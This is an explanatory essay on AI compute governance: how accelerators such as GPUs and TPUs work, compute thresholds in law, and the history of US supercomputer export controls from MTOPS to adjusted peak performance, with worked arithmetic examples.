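# Alternatives to GPUs and the governance of AI computing hardware

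## How AI chips work and why governments try to control them

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or information about it, to influence how people develop and use AI. ("Compute" means computing power.) The best-known measures are the export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022, which stop firms from selling China the chips most relevant to AI or the advanced machines for making them. Governments also subsidise computing for academics, build national AI supercomputers and require developers to report very large training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the approach, though the nineteen researchers who wrote it disagree about which measures, if any, would be wise.

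Most of these measures are designed for digital accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American firm Nvidia, and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) do the same job. Engineers know other ways to do it, using light, analogue currents, or circuits modelled on the brain. Whether today's controls would still work if AI developers moved to such hardware depends on what accelerators do and why they are fairly easy to control.

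### Multiplying matrices and moving weights

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. The layer holds a grid of numbers, its weights, and the chip multiplies the incoming list by that grid. Take a tiny layer with three inputs (5, 2 and 1) and two outputs. The weights for the first output are 2, −1 and 3, and those for the second are 0, 4 and 1. The chip keeps a running total for each output:

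| Step | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + (2 × 5) = 10 | 0 + (0 × 5) = 0 |
| 2 | 10 + (−1 × 2) = 8 | 0 + (4 × 2) = 8 |
| 3 | 8 + (3 × 1) = 11 | 8 + (1 × 1) = 9 |

Each cell is one multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total. Engineers usually count it as two operations, so this layer takes twelve. A language model with 35 billion weights does roughly 35 billion multiply-accumulates, or 70 billion operations, for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The steps are simple and the two columns do not depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of multiply-accumulate units can work on many outputs at once.

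Getting the weights to those units is harder. In the example, the chip fetches six weights from memory and uses each one once, for six steps of work. If a second list of inputs arrives at the same time, the chip can do twelve steps with the same six weights. In general, applying a grid of *m* by *n* weights to *b* lists at once takes *m* × *n* × *b* multiply-accumulates but only *m* × *n* fetches, so the chip uses each fetched weight *b* times. When *b* is small, the chip's speed is limited by how fast it can fetch weights from memory.

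Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that newer ones have overtaken, spends far longer reading weights than doing arithmetic when it serves one user. It can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. The 35-billion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, fills 70 billion bytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip needs 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic and 21 milliseconds of reading, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. The two times match only when about 300 users share each pass through the weights. This estimate leaves out the stored record of each user's conversation, which the chip also has to read. The H100's successor, the B200, is more than twice as fast at both arithmetic and reading, so it has nearly the same imbalance.

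Fetching data from memory also takes far more energy than computing with it. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that, on chips of that period, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules, while fetching 32 bits from memory outside the chip took several hundred or more. Newer memory has narrowed the gap but not closed it. With much of the rival hardware they have proposed, engineers are trying to shorten the distance data travels between memory and processor, or to eliminate it.

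### The accelerator and its suppliers

An accelerator uses two kinds of memory to keep its arithmetic units supplied with data. SRAM is inside the processor, next to the arithmetic units. It is very fast but takes up so much area that an H100 has only tens of megabytes of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and consists of stacked memory chips, connected to the processor by thousands of short wires. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Weights stream from the HBM into the SRAM, and software is written to reuse each one as many times as possible before the next arrives.

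Chipmakers call their manufacturing generations process nodes, which are labelled in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation with denser transistors, but Sastry and colleagues point out that the number stopped matching the size of any actual feature long ago. Denser transistors let chipmakers fit more arithmetic units and SRAM in the same area, and usually reduce the energy used per operation.

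Few firms can help make advanced AI chips. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs in the early 2020s. To print the finest patterns on silicon, factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the large majority of advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market at nodes of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC also does most of the last step, advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory on a shared base.

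Some of this concentration may not last. By 2023 a Chinese factory was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones despite the controls. Sastry and colleagues also note the argument that older lithography can be used instead of EUV, though it is considerably less efficient. But EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access cannot replace it quickly.

### What training and inference ask of a chip

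Inference, the running of a finished model, needs only the forward calculation in the table above. Training has to find the weights. The chips run the model on a piece of text, measure the error in its prediction, work backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjust all the weights slightly. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token of training text. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

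Training also takes far more memory. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores corrections and running averages alongside the weights. For the same 100-billion-weight model, that is 1.6 terabytes, or all the HBM on twenty H100s, not counting intermediate results. Thousands of chips work on one model and must repeatedly combine their corrections, so a slow network between them leaves fast chips idle part of the time.

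Inference is less demanding than training because the weights stay fixed, and engineers can often round them to 8 or even 4 bits with little harm to the model's performance. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a leading model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But companies run so many copies that inference takes a large amount of computing in total. Around 2020, Amazon put inference at 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload, and Google put it at 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy use.

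A chip could be excellent at inference and useless for training, but the two now overlap. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem and the training software rewards the better ones. Writing the attempts is inference, so hardware that can only run models could still do part of the work of improving them.

### Why hardware is the part that governments can hold

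AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute the easiest of these to govern.

Large-scale AI training is detectable because a leading model needs thousands of accelerators in one place, with the power supply and cooling to match. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and buildings on that scale need permits and show up in satellite images. However, most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and nothing visible from outside reveals what the chips inside are computing. Someone determined to hide a data centre could also build it underground.

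Excludability, the second property, means that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it. A chip running one customer's work cannot run another's at the same time, whereas anyone who has downloaded a paper or a set of weights can copy it at almost no cost. Renting weakens this control, because a customer who cannot buy accelerators may still be able to use them through a cloud provider. For this reason, proposals for compute governance often require cloud companies to identify their customers.

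Compute can also be measured. Officials can count chips, and each chip has a specified speed, memory size, memory bandwidth and rate of communication with its neighbours. Under US export rules, whether a chip needs a licence depends on a score calculated from its speed. Researchers outside government can measure compute too. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This figure is meaningful only because nearly all the chips counted do the same kind of digital arithmetic, and there is no obvious way to measure a machine that computes with light or analogue currents on the same scale.

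The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain, which supports the other three. There is one maker of EUV machines and one dominant factory, so a government with influence over a handful of firms can learn how many chips exist and where they go. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate algorithms low on being detectable and excludable and medium on the other two, and they rate finished models high only on supply concentration, because few organisations can produce one.

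These ratings describe the industry of the early 2020s. Physical objects will always be easier to withhold than files, whatever technology they use to compute. But a single factory dominates because of how one technology happened to develop, and this is the property that a change of hardware could most easily undo.

### Fixed capabilities and the frontier

Sastry and colleagues give three conditions under which control of ordinary accelerators works better: reaching a given level of capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a lot of compute requires a large data centre. All three have been weakening. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. The computing power a dollar buys in GPUs has doubled about every two to two and a half years. And if developers learn to split a training run across several smaller sites with little communication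 between them, they will have less need for giant, conspicuous data centres.

Better algorithms don't necessarily make hardware controls obsolete, the paper argues, because they affect a fixed capability and the frontier differently. Suppose algorithms improve so that the same result takes a third as many operations each year. A capability that requires 10²⁶ operations now would require about 10²⁴ four years later, within reach of many more developers. But the owners of the largest clusters would have the better algorithms too, and could use them to build something stronger still. The frontier followed this pattern up to 2023. The compute used for notable models doubled about every six months, much faster than chips got cheaper, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

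How much hardware controls help depends on the risk. Controlling the largest clusters keeps working against concerns about who leads in AI, or what the newest and least understood systems can do, as long as using more computing power produces better systems. For a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, hardware controls can only delay its spread. They may never have covered narrow models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure Sastry and colleagues give for models like GPT-4.

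### Compute thresholds

Some laws regulate models directly through a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model's developer has legal duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and since August 2025 the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶.

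In a well-run training job, an H100 typically sustains about 40 per cent of its peak speed. At that rate, completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take roughly 32,000 H100s and draw about 40 megawatts. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period would take about 3,200 chips and 4 megawatts, making it far less conspicuous. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs.

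In December 2026, new evidence suggested that frontier AI models took less computation to train than most outsiders had supposed. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published the company's internal data on model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits fast progress in algorithms. Reinforcement learning accounts for some of the gains. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored almost the same on raw text prediction, but rose from 130 to 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities.

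*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, published by IT之家, reports Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its Claude models this year with less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough for dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have exceeded the line, and that the harm to such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov's caution seems right about the largest models. Still, a rule that covers only runs above 10²⁶ operations would miss some models at or near the frontier, as Anthropic accepts. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company has recommended a line of 10²⁵ since June 2026,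 according to the IT之家 article. A draft bill in Congress uses the lower figure. The technology investor David Sacks, who says Anthropic wrote the draft, objects that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Leading developers still need hardware. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for experiments and running models for customers as well as final training runs. The size of a single training run has become a poorer guide to which developers are at the frontier. A developer's total stock of chips may be a better guide, and hardware controls can still limit that stock.

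### Would different hardware change the argument?

Sastry and colleagues discussed alternatives to GPUs in one footnote. They wrote that quantum computers are probably still distant and suit AI training poorly. Neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain, are mainly useful for inference and would probably need the existing silicon supply chain in the short term. Optical computing "remains mostly speculative". They added that more efficient hardware would not remove the need for computing power, so the role of compute governance might not change.

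This was a quick judgement made in early 2024, and the technologies have developed since. Its last step is also weaker than it looks, because the controls could fail even if AI needed as much computation as ever. That could happen if the new machines came from factories that no government was watching, or if nobody could say how many accelerators one of them matched in computing power. On the other hand, an exotic chip that only one company knows how to make would be easier to control than a GPU.

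The first question about any candidate hardware is therefore whether it can train leading models, or at least run them, cheaply enough for anyone to choose it over accelerators. If it can, the next question is which of the four properties would change: whether the machines would be easier or harder to detect, withhold and count, and whether they would still come from a few suppliers.

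## Supercomputer export controls and the rise of clusters, 1990s to 2006

For about fifteen years the United States controlled supercomputer exports mainly by speed. If a computer scored above a set threshold, its maker needed a licence to ship it to China, Russia and dozens of other countries. Between 1991 and 2002 the government raised that threshold almost a thousandfold, because computer makers had learned to build very fast machines out of ordinary parts. In 2006 it abandoned the scoring method.

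Supercomputer export controls were meant to keep other governments from using fast computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how the policy developed. Until the mid-1980s, American firms needed permission to send almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this impossible to enforce, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for machines such as the IBM PC-XT. Supercomputers were still rare, and nearly all of them came from American and Japanese firms. The two governments agreed in 1984 to control them jointly. They used a list of the ten or so fastest models until 1991, when they replaced it with a performance score.

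### Composite theoretical performance

The score was called composite theoretical performance and was measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, describes a three-step method for calculating it.

The manufacturer first worked out how many operations per microsecond each computing element could do at best. A computing element is a single arithmetic unit, so one chip usually contains several. The manufacturer then multiplied that rate by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in each number the unit handles:

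L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit unit got an adjustment factor of 1, a 32-bit unit 2/3 and a 16-bit unit 1/2. The last step was to add the units together, starting with the fastest. The first counted in full and each of the others at 0.75 if they all shared one memory. Units with separate memories counted for less as their number grew, down to 0.30 each beyond the 256th, and slow connections between them could lower their weight further.

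An imaginary chip runs at 500 million cycles a second and has one 64-bit adder and one 64-bit multiplier, each finishing one operation per cycle. Each unit scores 500 × 1 = 500. The chip scores 500 + (0.75 × 500) = 875 MTOPS, not counting any units for whole numbers.

This is a theoretical maximum that ignores the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory. The same delay leaves an H100 mostly idle when it serves one user.

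### Country tiers and a rising limit

From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, describes four tiers. Firms could sell freely to tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Tier 2, which included most of Latin America and South-East Asia, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered about fifty countries where officials feared weapons programmes or resale, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. At first, its limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

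The table follows the limit for the tier 3 countries. The first two rows date from before the tiers existed.

| Announcement | In force | Licence limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1991, agreement with Japan | 1992 | 195 |
| December 1993, agreement with Japan | February 1994 | 1,500 |
| 5 October 1995 | 25 January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military |
| July 1999 | By February 2000 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
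| 1 February 2000 | By August 2000 | 20,000 civilian |
| 30 August 2000 | Rule of 13 October 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | During 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2 January 2002 | 5 March 2002 | 190,000 |

Congress partly caused the gaps between the first two columns. A November 1997 law required the president to justify each increase in a written report. It also required exporters to give the Commerce Department ten days' notice of any sale to tier 3 above 2,000 MTOPS, and officials to visit the computers after delivery. The president could raise the notice level too, but only six months after reporting to Congress. When President Clinton announced an increase to 28,000 MTOPS on 30 August 2000, the White House treated the new licence limit as effective immediately, and the Commerce Department wrote it into the regulations on 13 October. Because of the six-month rule, the matching notice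 level did not take effect until 26 February 2001.

In January 2001 Clinton merged tier 2 into tier 1 and raised the tier 3 limit to 85,000. He would have preferred to end the controls because he saw no meaningful way to measure a computer, but the 1997 law prevented it. A decade earlier, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested tying them to the general level of performance.

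### From vector machines to microprocessors

When officials wrote the 1991 limit, a supercomputer was usually a vector machine, whose processors apply each instruction to a whole list of numbers rather than to a single pair. Firms such as Cray designed these processors themselves, built them in small numbers and sold complete machines for tens of millions of dollars. Many of the machines needed liquid cooling and special power supplies. The makers sold directly to users and sent engineers to help install and run the machines, so they knew where the machines were.

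Goodman and colleagues found that by 1995 a desktop workstation with one mass-produced microprocessor could match or beat a single-processor Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the late 1980s. Workstation makers had also begun to put four, sixteen or more microprocessors in one box with shared memory, and nearly all the largest parallel computers used chips developed for workstations. Many workstation makers sold through dealers, so nobody had a complete record of who owned the machines.

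The next step was the cluster, a set of separate computers that work as one through a network and software. In *Ultracomputers*, Bell (1992) had predicted that better chips and fierce competition would lead to "commodity supercomputing", and advised governments to wait three years for it instead of buying the expensive parallel machines then on sale.

India, which had no advanced chip industry, worked around export controls by building supercomputers from commercial processors. Its weather bureau had installed a Cray in 1986, under export conditions that kept the country's other scientists from using it. Indian institutes responded by building their own machines, and in 1992 they introduced the 64-processor Param 8600.

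### The Stanford study and the limit of controllability

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study, to find out where the limit should be. The researchers had about three months. The study argued that the policy depended on three premises: some national security problems need very fast computers, some hostile countries have the skill to use the results, and such computers have features that let governments control them. Controls would have no purpose without the first two and would not work without the third.

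Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree that depended on a computer's power and size, the price of its cheapest version, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units its maker sold, and whether the maker sold directly or through dealers. They assumed that a model could no longer be controlled after two years of open sales, because by then the first buyers were replacing their machines and the maker no longer knew where the old ones went.

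The limit of controllability was the performance of the fastest computer that nobody could realistically track. The study estimated it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and forecast about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. A licence limit below that level would burden American firms and stop hardly anyone. To find an upper bound, the researchers asked military users how much computing their work required. One group of research tasks required at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational tasks, such as battlefield surveillance, at least about 10,000. This left a narrow range in which a limit could be enforced and still block useful computing.

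The band was also moving, because computers that no one could track got faster every year, while the computing that a given task needed stayed the same or fell as programmers improved their methods. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray of only 958 MTOPS. Sastry and colleagues later described the same problem for AI, where hardware controls can delay a fixed capability but not contain it for good. Goodman and colleagues gave clusters little attention, but they foresaw that the third premise could fail if the industry turned to "basically uncontrollable building blocks that can be combined in powerful configurations".

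### The auditors' first objection

The Clinton administration relied heavily on the study for its 1996 limits. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, thought the study too weak for that purpose. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) objected that the Stanford researchers had offered no data to show that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The researchers had called the cost of tracking them intolerable without estimating it, and had put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. They also had not assessed what China or Russia could do with such machines, though that was part of their task. They replied that the government had not collected the information. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS,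 well below the level the researchers considered uncontrollable.

GAO also surveyed the market and found it more concentrated than claims of worldwide availability implied. American companies dominated sales abroad. Three Japanese firms competed with them globally, and one German and one British firm competed mainly in Europe. All five foreign firms were subject to export controls much like the American ones. China, India and Russia built fast computers only in small numbers and of lower quality. China's computers probably performed at about 2,500 MTOPS, although it had announced one of 13,000 MTOPS. A tier 3 country could not readily buy a computer above 2,000 MTOPS outside the United States without restrictions.

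After the 1996 change, the number of licences the Commerce Department approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American firms shipped 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

GAO and the Stanford researchers were partly arguing about different things, so they could both be right. GAO asked whether China could buy from another seller, and mostly it could not. The Stanford group doubted that American firms could keep track of computers that they and their dealers were selling by the thousand. GAO's complaint about the missing evidence was fair, but the forecast turned out to be too cautious. By late 2000 the industry expected ordinary four-processor computers to score about 24,000 MTOPS.

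### Clusters pass the limit

Two years later, GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reached a harsher conclusion on different grounds. It found the system ineffective because it controlled single machines, while anyone could join several uncontrolled ones into a faster one. Clusters of readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, above the tier 3 limit of 28,000.

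A small cluster could exceed the limit. In autumn 2000 the industry was expecting a new mass-market processor that scored 6,100 MTOPS. A desktop computer with one such chip could go to China without a licence or even advance notice. Twenty of these desktops have a combined score of 122,000 MTOPS, but GAO warned that simply adding scores is misleading, since a cluster loses time handing out tasks and exchanging results. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. At a third of their combined score, the twenty desktops would still rate roughly 40,000 MTOPS, well over the limit. By Livermore's estimate, linking them would add 10 to 30 per cent to the price of the computers.

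Clusters suit problems that a programmer can divide into pieces, such as a weather forecast in which each computer handles one patch of the map and swaps results with its neighbours. They work poorly on problems that can't be divided this way, and they are too slow for some battlefield uses. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without the software that a supercomputer maker supplied, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would trouble India and China less, because skilled labour there was plentiful and cheap. One Indian facility that the United States had blacklisted over weapons work was already advertising its own cluster design.

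Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was a poor measure even of a single computer, since real performance could differ from the score by a factor of two. GAO collected twelve alternatives but did not test them, and most did not address clusters. Officials could count processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They could restrict networking equipment, but factories worldwide made it cheaply. They could attach monitoring devices to exported computers, but this would require the buyer's cooperation and would not reveal what the computer was running.

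Within the next five months, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also called for an end to MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the two bodies disagreed about what should follow. The board put more trust in controls on software, while the institute believed no measure would work and wanted to abolish the controls. Defenders of MTOPS replied that a flawed measure was better than none.

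GAO also objected to the president's reasons for each increase. The 1997 law required every report to cover all the military uses of computers up to the new limit and their effect on national security. The president's report of August 2000 mentioned 22 uses. A follow-up to the Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, had listed 172, of which 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the president was freeing from controls. The president's report did not assess how any of the uses would affect American security. GAO objected again in 2002 and 2006 to the way the government justified higher thresholds.

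### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new measure called adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States adopted it on 24 April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that MTOPS had put cheap microprocessors on a level with special-order supercomputers. Microprocessors had gained fast circuits for short numbers, for use in video and sound, and counting these overstated their speed at scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The new formula is simpler:

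APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is a processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second (teraflops). W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The bureau gave vector processors the higher weight because vector machines did more useful work at the same theoretical peak, though it called the ratio a rough approximation. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the limit for tier 3 was 0.75 WT.

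Consider two imaginary supercomputers with the same peak speed:

| | Ordinary processors | Vector processors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | 200 | 125 |
| Cycles per second | 2.5 billion | 1 billion |
| 64-bit operations per cycle | 4 | 16 |
| Combined peak | 2 teraflops | 2 teraflops |
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0.6 WT | 1.8 WT |
| Licence for tier 3 | No | Yes |

The formula applies only to processors that special hardware joins into one machine, so exporters must leave out combinations that run over ordinary networks. If a buyer built the first machine from 100 two-processor servers on a local network, each server would score 0.006 WT and the cluster as a whole would have no score.

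The bureau had therefore stopped trying to control commodity clusters. One reason it gave for setting the limit where it did was that Chinese clusters were already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. It still hoped to control vector machines and clusters with proprietary connections, which it considered more valuable to weapons designers and easier to track. The new limit exempted every computer that the 190,000 MTOPS limit had exempted, along with some faster ones. Firms had filed 459 licence applications in fiscal year 1995, but they now filed so few that the bureau expected a fall of about 90 per cent over the next six months to mean six fewer applications.

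Under this formula, a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero. Neural networks mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so an AI chip designed only for those numbers could be extremely fast and still score zero. The same control list rated graphics accelerators separately, by their drawing speed. Total processing performance, the measure that the United States now applies to AI chips, again includes operations on shorter numbers.

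### Failure, delay or retreat

The controls probably did delay hostile countries' access to supercomputers during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues knew of few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. The fastest machine that the Soviet Union put into series production, in the mid-1980s, had a peak of 94 million operations a second, against 160 million for the Cray-1 of 1976. It is hard to say how much of that gap the controls caused, because the Soviet chip industry was weak anyway. Later there were clear violations. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory received 17 American computers illegally, and in 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

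Commercial pressure explains much of the timing of the looser controls. The White House set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because firms expected to be selling a 26,000-MTOPS computer widely within months. The limit of 190,000 matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. Neither limit came from an estimate of what a weapons designer could do with the machine. Direct sales to China made up only about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components in 2004. The industry's larger argument was that foreign rivals would take the business it had to refuse, invest the profits in research and eventually overtake it.

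GAO's market survey suggests that the government gave up more control in 1996 than it had to. A limit of 2,000 MTOPS on single machines might have stayed effective for a few more years, at some cost to American firms. By 2000 it would have achieved little, because a buyer could get the same power from desktop computers. No limit on complete machines could have prevented that, and the government had no workable way to limit the parts.

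AI chips differ most from the computers of the 1990s in how concentrated the supply of processors is. A handful of firms also made supercomputers, but that concentration stopped helping export controls once the processors came from a mass market. AI accelerators still come from a few suppliers. American limits are now based on the performance of each chip instead of the finished computer, so buyers cannot avoid them by joining controlled chips together.

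The clusters that train leading AI models are also far larger and more conspicuous than the twenty desktops that were enough to exceed the limit of 2000, which anyone could buy without attracting notice. That will remain true at least until developers can spread the work over ordinary networks. But buyers can still cluster chips that fall below the current limit, as they did in the 1990s. The history of supercomputer controls would repeat itself if AI developers could do their work at a tolerable cost on chips sold by the million for other purposes.

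## How graphics processors became the hardware of AI

Modern AI began on graphics processors sold by the million for video games. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a record-breaking image-recognition network on two consumer gaming cards. Since then chipmakers have specialised the graphics processor for multiplying matrices, and cloud companies have designed rival chips. This specialisation lets governments single out AI hardware far more easily than they could in 2012. How long that lasts depends partly on whether AI continues to need this kind of chip.

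### From drawing triangles to training networks

A graphics processor (GPU) draws a scene as many small triangles. It multiplies the position of each corner by a small matrix to find where the corner falls on the screen, then works out a colour for each pixel. These calculations are simple and mostly independent, so designers gave graphics chips many small arithmetic units, where an ordinary processor (CPU) has a few complex ones. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) compared a typical GPU with a typical CPU. The GPU ran at about a third of the CPU's clock speed but did roughly a hundred times as many calculations per cycle.

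Early graphics chips could run only the drawing steps their designers had built in. Around 2001, chipmakers began to let programmers replace some of those steps with small programs, and researchers realised that a program for colouring pixels could also multiply matrices. By 2004, a few researchers were running neural networks this way. Nvidia made such work much easier in 2007 with CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs without having to write their calculations as graphics operations.

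The Toronto researchers Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained their network, now called AlexNet, on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network had 60 million weights and was too big to train on one card, so they put half of it on each. Training took five to six days. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15 per cent of the pictures, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The same year, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) points out that a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

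### A speed limit for drawing lines

American officials were already controlling graphics chips when these experiments began, but they based the controls on how fast the chips could draw. The computer chapter of the 2001 US control list, *Category 4*, set a limit of 200 million on the "three dimensional vector rate" of graphics accelerators. A vector here is a short line on the screen, unrelated to Cray's vector machines. The list defines only the two-dimensional vector rate, which is the number of randomly oriented ten-pixel lines a chip can generate per second. A separate entry, for anti-terrorism controls, set a much lower three-dimensional limit of 400,000.

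A chip's line-drawing rate doesn't measure how many multiply-accumulates it can do, how many weights it can hold or how fast it can read them. The same list did limit the combined arithmetic speed of add-in boards, but exempted boards "inherently limited" by their design to graphics. That description fit graphics hardware until programmers could run their own code on it. By 2012, when the difference began to matter, gamers around the world owned millions of suitable cards.

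### Google's TPU and the systolic array

From 2006, Google considered buying or building special chips for its data centres, but the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. In 2013 its engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip Google built in response. Google designed and deployed it in 15 months, aiming for ten times the cost-effectiveness of a GPU. The chip could only do inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

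The first TPU had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units in a 256 by 256 grid, working on 8-bit integers. The grid is a systolic array, in which numbers move to the next cell on each clock cycle. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) describes each cell as basically a multiply-accumulate unit with a little extra circuitry for storing a number and passing it on.

The layer in the earlier example has three inputs and two outputs, with weights of 2, −1 and 3 for the first output and 0, 4 and 1 for the second. It fits an array with one row for each input and one column for each output. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Inputs then move from left to right, and running totals move down. Each row starts one tick after the row above, so that an input reaches a cell at the same moment as the total it contributes to.

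Suppose the chip sends input list A (5, 2, 1) through the array, followed one tick later by list B (1, 3, 2). The table gives the total each cell computes at each tick.

| Tick | Row 1, weight 2 | Row 1, weight 0 | Row 2, weight −1 | Row 2, weight 4 | Row 3, weight 3 | Row 3, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 10 | | | | | |
| 2 | B: 2 | A: 0 | A: 8 | | | |
| 3 | | B: 0 | B: −1 | A: 8 | A: 11 | |
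| 4 | | | | B: 12 | B: 5 | A: 9 |
| 5 | | | | | | B: 14 |

At tick 2, for example, the cell with weight −1 receives the input 2 from the left and the total 10 from above, and passes down 10 + (−1 × 2) = 8. The bottom row outputs 11 and 9 for list A, and 5 and 14 for list B. The array does twelve multiply-accumulates in five ticks. In general, an array with *r* rows and *c* columns takes *r* + *c* + *b* − 2 ticks to process *b* lists, so a long stream of lists keeps nearly every cell busy.

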